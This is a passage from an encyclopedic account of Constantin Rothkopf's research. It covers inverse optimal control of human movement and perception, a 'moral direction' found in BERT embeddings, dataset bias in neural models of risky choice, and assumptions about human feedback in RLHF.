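The soft-max rule represents every source of variability in behaviour with a single number, η. A person reaching for a cup may miss because they saw it badly, their hand shook, or they were not trying very hard. Inverse optimal control, which infers goals from behaviour as inverse reinforcement learning does, but for continuous movement, can estimate these causes separately.

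Noise in human movement grows with the strength of the muscle command, and people judge large magnitudes less precisely than small ones. A sensible person therefore moves more gently than they would if their muscles were perfectly reliable, and an observer who overlooks this may mistake caution for a dislike of effort. Standard methods of inverse optimal control assumed that the noise stayed the same size. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) removed that assumption in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*.

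They also separated what the person knows from what the researcher knows. The person has only a noisy impression of where their hand is, and acts on an estimate. The researcher can record the hand's position but can't observe the impression or the estimate, so the method has to infer what the person believed. For each candidate cost function, it computes how an optimal person would estimate and move. It then predicts the hand's next position at each moment and uses any difference from the recording to update the inferred belief. The method selects the cost function that makes the whole recording most probable. The exact probabilities are impractical to compute with this kind of noise, so the researchers replaced them at each step with a bell curve of the same mean and variance.

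On simulated reaching movements, the average error on a logarithmic scale was 0.027, compared with 1.766 for a version without the realistic noise and 0.702 for one with constant noise set to the correct average. The paper's only real movements came from a rhesus monkey, and the evidence from them is that simulated reaches with the estimated costs looked like the monkey's. The researchers also took the amount of noise as given and estimated only the costs. Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models*, showed that when noise grows with the command, it affects even the average movement, so a wrong figure for the noise can distort the estimated costs. Their method estimates both the noise and the costs, though they tested it only in simulation.

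### What people believe about a moving target

All these methods assumed that people understand the task they are doing. In *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, Straub and Rothkopf (2022) allowed for the possibility that people misunderstand it. They reanalysed data from other laboratories in which people followed a randomly drifting blob with a computer mouse, and again assumed constant noise, which was reasonable for this task.

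They compared four models, each containing the previous one as a special case. The simplest describes only perception, as if the cursor showed exactly where the person thought the blob was. The second adds imprecise movement, and the third adds a penalty for effort, which makes the cursor lag behind. In the fourth, the person may also have false beliefs about how the blob moves. For example, a person who thinks it has momentum will overshoot when it changes direction.

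For all three people in the main data set, the model that allowed for false beliefs scored best at predicting new data, even after a correction for its greater flexibility. Two of the three seemed to believe, wrongly, that the blob had a velocity. In a second experiment, where people tracked a target with a finger, this model scored best for two of three people. The inferred beliefs are somewhat uncertain because the model represents the position of the cursor but not the momentum of the hand, so an overshoot caused by the hand could appear as a false belief about the blob.

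The practical purpose was to measure eyesight faster. In simulations, two minutes of tracking gave estimates of a person's perceptual uncertainty between 0.8 and 1.3 times its true value. A traditional test with 800 trials, lasting about 20 minutes, gives a range of 0.6 to 1.6. Straub and Rothkopf also compared the models' estimates with results from a traditional test that the same three people had taken with the same blobs. Except at the lowest contrast, the full model's estimates were on average 2.39 times those of the traditional test, and the perception-only model's were 3.46 times.

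The article originally gave these factors as 1.20 and 1.73. Straub and Rothkopf (2024), *Correction*, explains that the code had multiplied the traditional results by √2 where it should have divided. They say that this does not qualitatively change any of the conclusions, and the full model remains better by the same proportion. But its estimate is now 139% above the traditional one instead of 20%, which no longer looks like near agreement. Straub and Rothkopf point out that traditional tests also disagree with one another. That is a fair reason not to treat any one of them as the truth, but the model probably still leaves out something that affects tracking. At the lowest contrast the factor rises to 4.40, and they suggest that people may give up following a blob they can barely see.

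Other researchers have responded to the method. *Continuous psychophysics for two-variable experiments; A new “Bayesian participant” approach* offers a competing model with fewer equations and parameters, designed for experiments in which two things change at once. *Study protocol TransTAM*, a planned study of emotional disorders, includes the Darmstadt method because earlier studies had linked anxiety to less variable movement and major depression to a higher subjective cost of physical effort.

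### Bent arms and dark rooms

The 2021 and 2022 methods work only if the effects of an action add up. Arm movements don't meet this condition, because turning the elbow by ten degrees moves the hand in a direction that depends on the angle of the shoulder. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to such tasks by treating the curved relationship as a straight line near each recorded point. The researcher still needs no record of the person's muscle commands.

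They compared it with an older soft-max method, which attributes the person's variability to random choice and does not model what the person can see. On simulated reaching, the new method's median error was 11% of the true value, compared with 93% for the older method. On simulated navigation, the median errors were 31% and 199%.

In one example from Straub and colleagues, an agent has to reach a target in a partly dark room. It first goes towards the light, away from the target, and then turns back. It might do this because it can see its own position better in the light, or because it likes the light. When they simulated an agent with no liking for light, their method correctly attributed the detour to poor vision in the dark, while the older method attributed it to a desire to be on the bright side of the room. Similarly, someone may glance at a pan on the stove because it helps with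 the cooking or just out of habit.

All the data in this paper, including the data for the reaching and navigation tasks, came from simulated agents. The method also represents a belief as a single best guess with some uncertainty around it. If a person thinks a cup is in either the left or the right cupboard, that guess falls between the two, where the person is sure the cup is not. Making a sandwich, the final goal of ACTOR, involves many beliefs of this kind.

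### A neural network in place of the actor

The 2021 and 2022 methods assumed quadratic costs, so missing by two centimetres was four times as bad as missing by one, and overshooting was as bad as undershooting. Researchers often choose quadratic costs because they make the mathematics easy, without evidence that people's costs are quadratic. *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024, for the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference) made it possible to use almost any cost function with a few adjustable numbers. The trade-off was a return to single responses, such as one throw, instead of continuous movement.

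They start from a Bayesian actor model, a model of a person who combines prior beliefs with noisy perception and then picks the action with the lowest expected cost. For most cost functions no formula gives that action, so a computer has to search for it. To infer someone's costs from 60 throws, it would have to repeat the search for every throw and every candidate set of costs and beliefs, many thousands of times over. Straub and colleagues trained a small neural network to supply the answer directly. Its training objective is the expected cost itself:

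L(ψ) = E_{p(s | m)} [ E_{p(r | f(θ, m))} [ ℓ(r, s) ] ]

Here m is what the person perceives, s is the true distance, and θ stands for the person's prior, perceptual uncertainty, motor noise and costs. The network, with adjustable weights ψ, takes θ and m and returns an intended action f(θ, m). The actual response r varies around that intention, and ℓ(r, s) is the cost of responding r when the truth is s. In each training step, the computer draws many possible values of s and r, averages the cost, and adjusts the weights to lower it. Training needs no supplied answers because the correct action is defined as the one that minimises the average cost.

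Training the network takes 10 minutes. After that, drawing 20,000 samples from the posterior distribution for a typical data set of 60 trials takes 10 seconds. Where an exact formula exists, the network's results closely match it.

Straub and colleagues then fitted seven cost functions to human data from three earlier experiments, and showed the results for one person from each. The first person, throwing bean bags, overshot near targets and undershot far ones. In the fitted model, this pattern came from a prior belief centred close to the true average distance. The data slightly favoured a cost function that treats overshooting and undershooting differently. The second person, sliding a virtual puck by holding down a button, tended to fall a little short, but the data did not distinguish between the cost functions. The third had to produce a given force and did so quite accurately. The best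 model for this person combined the size of the error with a cost for effort, but the inferred prior belief varied greatly with the choice of cost function.

### Two explanations for one reach

The puck and the force raise the question of identifiability, which is whether two explanations predict different behaviour, so that data can distinguish them. In a made-up example, a person reaches for a target at 10 and on average gets to 9. Anna does this because she expects targets to be near 0, with a variance of 9, and her eyesight has a variance of 1. Her best estimate weights what she sees by 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9, so she reaches 9 on average. Ben has no expectations about where the target is, but he dislikes effort. If a is his reach and s is the target, his cost is (a − s)² + a²/9. His expected cost is lowest when a is 1 / (1 + 1/9), or 0.9, times what he sees, so he also reaches 9 on average.

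We can tell Anna and Ben apart by blurring the target, but not by adding more targets, because both reach nine tenths of the way to wherever they see the target, with the same scatter. If blur raises the sensory variance to 3, Anna trusts her eyes less, and the weight falls to 9 / (9 + 3), or 0.75, so she reaches 7.5 on average. Ben still reaches 9 on average, because blur makes his reaches more variable but does not change how much he dislikes effort.

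Straub and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind and tested them in simulation. They could estimate both the prior and the cost of effort well from 45 trials at each of two levels of blur, but 90 trials at a single level gave estimates that were more uncertain and harder to separate. They also found that behaviour depends mainly on the ratio between the width of the prior and the perceptual uncertainty, so they advise measuring perceptual uncertainty in a separate experiment. The disagreement between tracking and traditional tests therefore affects estimates of the prior. If a researcher enters a perceptual uncertainty that is 2.39 times too high, the person's prior will also appear about 2.39 times too wide.

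The remedy works only if the costs, or the beliefs, stay the same when the target is blurred. Straub and Rothkopf give a reason to doubt this when they suggest that people may stop trying with the faintest blobs. Suppose Ben makes less effort for a target he can hardly see, and the last term of his cost rises from a²/9 to a²/3. He then reaches three quarters of the way (1 / (1 + 1/3)), which is 7.5, the same as Anna. To tell them apart, a researcher would need some measure of Ben's effort other than his reaches.

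## Studies of AI systems and statements on AI

Rothkopf has co-written studies of machine-learned models, which other researchers can check against data. He has also signed a few public statements about how AI developers should interpret people's judgements and how people should explain AI systems. These statements are arguments without original data.

### A moral direction in a language model

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) asked whether a language model picks up people's sense of right and wrong from its training text. Rothkopf and Kersting were among the five authors, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2022. They studied BERT, which Google had trained to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles. BERT is much older and simpler than today's chatbots.

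A version of BERT adapted for whole sentences turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which works like a position on a map with hundreds of dimensions. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The researchers chose 54 verbs, ranging from "murder" through neutral ones such as "go" to "smile". They put each verb into ten questions, such as "Should I …?" and "Is it polite to …?", and averaged the ten embeddings. Principal component analysis then found the line along which the verbs were most spread out. The researchers called this line the moral direction, m. A new phrase with embedding u gets a score from its position along the line:

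score(u, m) = u · m

BERT's scores were rescaled so that "killing people" got −1. For comparison, 29 people in Darmstadt and 234 recruited online from ten countries answered yes or no to the same kind of question about 117 actions. BERT's scores correlated with the share of yes answers at 0.78 in the first group and 0.79 in the second, where 1 is a perfect correlation. "Killing time" scored 0.4, close to the 0.3 and 0.1 that the two groups gave it, so the score does not depend on the verb alone. But BERT scored "eating meat" at −0.6, while the online participants gave it 0.8.

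The researchers also used the direction to filter the output of another model, GPT-2. Before GPT-2 added each word, the filter scored the text so far with each likely next word and removed words that took the score below a threshold. The researchers tested this on prompts that already leaned towards abuse, using an automatic tool to identify toxic text. Without the filter, at least one of ten continuations was toxic for 71% of the prompts. With the threshold at zero, this fell to 31%.

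Researchers can read people's approval and disapproval out of BERT's embeddings, but BERT may make no use of that information, so the results do not show that it has values, if values are supposed to guide what a system does. The researchers say they did not try to show that language models understand morality, and they warn against using them for moral advice. The direction from good to bad stood out partly because they had chosen verbs that differed in that way. When they picked verbs at random, the main direction accounted for 15% of the variation instead of 26%, and its scores correlated with people's answers only moderately or not at all.

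*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that Rothkopf also co-wrote, tested the method in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. The method worked about equally well in all five, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.86. But the models relied heavily on single words and handled negation poorly, and the differences between languages did not necessarily match differences between their speakers.

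In the same paper, Hämmerl and her co-authors averaged an English model's numbers for each word, and the resulting scores had a correlation of −0.13 with people's answers. The correlation rose to 0.86 after they trained the model further on pairs of sentences. The 2022 study used a model with extra training of this kind, so some of the moral direction may have come from that training rather than from the text BERT was originally trained on.

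Researchers have since moved from reading such directions to changing them. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a moral direction to a model's internal state while the model is running, to test whether its behaviour changes. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, asked whether the components that change a model's moral answers are specific to morality. They used pairs of phrases that differ in one respect, either moral (comforting or mocking a crying child) or non-moral (manners, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence). In all 14 models, the components that changed moral answers changed the other kinds of judgement about as much. Many supposedly moral features mostly responded to the word "morally" in the prompt.

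The 2022 study had no such comparison. Its most positive verbs were "congratulate", "compliment", "welcome" and "smile", which concern manners at least as much as morals, so "approval direction" might have been a safer name. The newer models do contain some information specific to morality, since they could usually identify which standard a phrase involved. Removing the direction that carried this information weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested.

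Newer models' moral answers are also unstable. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Zhang (2026) added emotional but irrelevant pictures and stories to moral questions, which shifted models' judgements by over 30%, even in clear-cut cases. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists earlier studies in which rewording a question or changing its format was enough to change models' judgements. A single score per phrase, as in the 2022 method, is of little use for predicting how a model will respond to the same phrase in a different setting.

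### Networks trained on choices between gambles

The second study is closer to Rothkopf's own field because its networks learned to predict people's decisions. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) argued in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* that machine learning had not clearly improved on psychological theories of risky choice because it lacked data. They presented choices13k, a dataset of more than 240,000 human judgements on over 13,000 decision problems. Peterson and others later trained a network on this dataset and reported that it outperformed every theory proposed by a human researcher. One commentator suggested letting algorithms invent the theories instead.

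*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) tested whether a neural network trained on people's choices had learned how people choose in general or only how the people in one data set had chosen. Rothkopf was the last of the paper's seven authors. One data set, choices13k, came from 14,711 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The older one, CPC15, came from laboratory experiments at two Israeli universities, in which 446 participants chose between 150 pairs of gambles.

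Each network received a description of two gambles and predicted what share of people would choose the second. The laboratory data set was too small to train a network alone, so the researchers first trained its network on artificial choices from a psychological model. They then tested each network on gambles from both sources that were not in its training data. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

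| Network | Laboratory gambles | Online gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on laboratory choices | 7 | 17 |
| Trained on online choices | 14 | 11 |
| Trained on laboratory choices, with noise added | 12 | 12 |

The network trained on online choices did worse on laboratory choices than on online ones, although it was trained on far more gambles. Other machine-learning methods showed the same pattern, which suggests that the cause lay in the data rather than in one type of network.

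To find out how the data differed, the researchers looked at where the two networks disagreed. The payoffs and probabilities alone explained 12% of the variation in the disagreement. Adding measures from psychology and economics, such as the difference in average payoff, raised this to 58%. One useful measure was stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, and more likely for some amounts. For example, a gamble with a 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12 dominates one with an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12. When one gamble dominated, the share of laboratory participants who chose it was nearly always between 84% and 100%. Online, the range was 62% to 97%.

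Thomas and colleagues proposed that the online participants chose more randomly. In their model, a fraction g of people guess and the rest choose as the laboratory participants did, but less consistently:

P = g/2 + (1 − g) · p′, where log[p′ / (1 − p′)] = f · log[p / (1 − p)]

Here p is the share the laboratory network predicts, and an f below 1 moves that share towards one half. The best estimates were g = 0.28 and f = 0.62. If the network predicts that 95% of people will choose the better gamble, p′ is 86%, and including the guessers lowers the prediction to 76%. For a choice between two options, multiplying the log odds by f has the same effect as lowering η in the soft-max rule.

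The added noise removed most of the laboratory network's disadvantage online. The researchers had estimated g and f from online choices, so this was not a prediction, but two numbers are very few to fit to more than 13,000 gambles. The evidence that 28% of people were guessing is weaker, because the data contain only the share of participants who made each choice, so nobody can check whether particular individuals guessed. The two groups also differed in country, pay and procedure. Thomas and colleagues add that laboratory participants are not necessarily the better standard, since online workers did better on a test of attention in one earlier comparison.

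### The 2024 workshop on human feedback

Developers who use people's choices to train AI systems face a similar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare an AI system's outputs, such as two answers to a question, and say which is better. The developer trains a reward model to predict these judgements, then uses reinforcement learning to make the system produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This requires a human-feedback model, an assumption about how a judgement reflects what the person wants. The usual model is the soft-max rule, with η set to 1, applied to the total reward the person supposedly sees in each output.

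On 26 July 2024, Rothkopf held a workshop on these assumptions at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna with Thomas Kleine Buening, Harshit Sikchi, Scott Niekum, Aadirupa Saha, Lirong Xia and Dimitrakakis, his co-author from 2011. Their joint announcement, *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, describes aligning AI with human intentions and values as one of the main barriers to using it safely and ethically. According to the announcement, current approaches mostly rely on "highly questionable assumptions" about what human feedback means. Nothing indicates which of the seven organisers drafted the text.

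The announcement names rationality in decision-making, rationality in forming beliefs, and a homogeneous population. The soft-max rule allows only for random mistakes. If annotators tend to choose the more confident of two answers because checking the facts takes effort, the reward model will learn to reward confidence. The organisers' call for papers (2024) lists effort in decision-making among its topics, and much of Rothkopf's laboratory work deals with this subject.

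Annotators' irrational or false beliefs also distort their ratings. For example, an annotator who is wrong about a date will mark down the answer that gives it correctly. More annotators will help if their errors are unrelated, but not if most of them believe the same myth.

Suppose that annotators are assumed to be homogeneous, but 60 out of 100 firmly want short answers and 40 firmly want long ones. A single reward function can only represent this as a slight preference for short answers, shared by everyone (a reward difference of about 0.4). A system trained to maximise that reward will tend to give everyone short answers, including the 40 who dislike them. The method that Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf published in 2011 avoids this by using a separate reward function for each person, but it requires a record of who made each judgement.

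The longer text on the workshop's website, ICML (2024), adds that these assumptions "remain mostly unchallenged by the community". That is a fair description of common practice but too strong for research, because by 2024 several groups had already proposed other models of how people give feedback, including some that allow for false beliefs.

The website of the *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)*, held in Vancouver, repeats the passage (ICML, 2025). It does not list Rothkopf as an organiser, speaker, panellist or author, so this is not a second statement by him. Kleine Buening is the only organiser who took part in both years.

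### Changing the model or changing the answers

*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), by other researchers, also calls for more accurate models of human decisions for robots and control systems, and recommends building them by combining machine learning with large sets of human choices. The results of Thomas and colleagues suggest a risk in this approach, because an engineer who used the online choices would base a robot's model of people on participants who picked the worse option more often than those in the laboratory.

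In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, including Niekum (2025), added the annotator's beliefs about the AI system, which the standard models leave out. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. An annotator who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If training then produces a car that drives less than perfectly, it may go over the edge by following that preference. In their model, people judge each action by how well things would go if the system afterwards behaved as they expect. An experiment with people confirmed that changing these expectations significantly changed their preferences.

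The opposite remedy is to keep the simple model and get people to answer as it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a game in which a vehicle loses a point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these rules and then compared short clips of the vehicle moving.

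Suppose the goal is six moves away. In clip A, the vehicle makes three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. The most common preference model adds up the points within each clip, so it ranks A higher. The vehicle in A needs nine more moves to reach the goal and can finish with at most 40 points, while the vehicle in B needs three and can finish with 44. A rival model, based on regret, measures how far each clip falls short of the best possible play and ranks B higher. A developer who assumes the wrong model will misinterpret a person's choice between the clips.

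The researchers first displayed the relevant number, either points or regret, beside each clip. People's answers moved towards the corresponding model, and the reward functions learned from those answers led to near-optimal play more often. This shows only that people can be influenced, because a developer who could calculate those numbers would already know the reward function and would not need feedback.

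Next, the researchers trained participants to work out one of the numbers for themselves, with ten people in each group. Answers again moved towards the chosen model. Near-optimal play became more common with training in regret, but results were comparatively poor for people trained to add up points. When newly trained participants judged a different game, those taught to add up points still followed their model, but those taught regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret was too tiring to apply in an unfamiliar game. Rewording the question, the easiest method, had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

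To build better models of people, developers need enough varied choices to tell a preference from a false belief, made by people like those who will later give the feedback. Training annotators requires their time and concentration, and a rule they can apply to new tasks. It also does not address most of the complaint raised at the workshop, because someone who has learned to compare clips by regret can still be wrong about the facts, and two people who apply the rule perfectly will still disagree if they want different things.

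Some direct evidence supports training people on the narrower problem of which quantity to judge, though it comes from small groups playing simple games. Most RLHF for language models has people compare single answers, where adding up points and measuring regret give largely the same result. The remedies can also be combined. Dandekar and colleagues propose a richer model of people and also suggest giving annotators more accurate beliefs about the system they are judging.

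### Explaining machines by their goals

In the October 2025 interview with ProLOEWE, Rothkopf said that when a medical AI system recommends a treatment, doctors and patients want to know which factors led to the recommendation. He pointed out that people are also black boxes, since no one understands the brain in all its details, but we can still explain one another's behaviour. When a child on a bicycle avoids an obstacle, we say that the child looked ahead, saw it and decided to steer left, without describing billions of neurons. Cognitive science can express such explanations mathematically, in terms of goals, strategies or rules, and the aim of WhiteBox was to apply them to machines.

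The obvious objection is that an explanation of this kind may fit a system's behaviour without matching how the system works. For example, a program trained to detect pneumonia from X-rays might instead learn to detect a small mark printed by the scanner at one hospital, if all the sickest patients in its training data came from there. The explanation that it looks for signs of pneumonia would predict its answers well until another hospital used it. The findings of Liga and colleagues give a real example. Removing the components behind a language model's verdict on theft would weaken its verdicts on rudeness and imprudence just as much, so the natural explanation, that the model applies a moral standard to theft, may not match how it works.

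Rothkopf's approach partly addresses this. A mathematical explanation makes predictions about new situations, so researchers can test it by moving the obstacle or covering the mark on the X-ray, but they have to think of the right test. The identifiability problem applies to machines as well as people, and with machines the rival explanation may be a shortcut that involves no goal of the relevant kind.

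Examining more directly how a network uses its inputs does not guarantee a useful explanation either. In the gambling study, Thomas and colleagues applied SHAP, a popular method that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction. It ranked basic payoffs and probabilities highest, and did not lead in any straightforward way to dominance or the other psychological measures that best explained why the networks disagreed. The researchers had found these measures by starting from existing theory. The doctor in Rothkopf's example would be sensible to ask for both kinds of explanation and to worry when they conflict.

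Rothkopf does not appear to have commented publicly on catastrophic risks from AI, when AI might match or exceed human abilities, or how governments should regulate it, though a podcast remark or a signature on an open letter may have been missed. In the joint interview, Kersting, not Rothkopf, made the comments about the exponential speed of AI research and about other countries setting the course if Germany hesitates.
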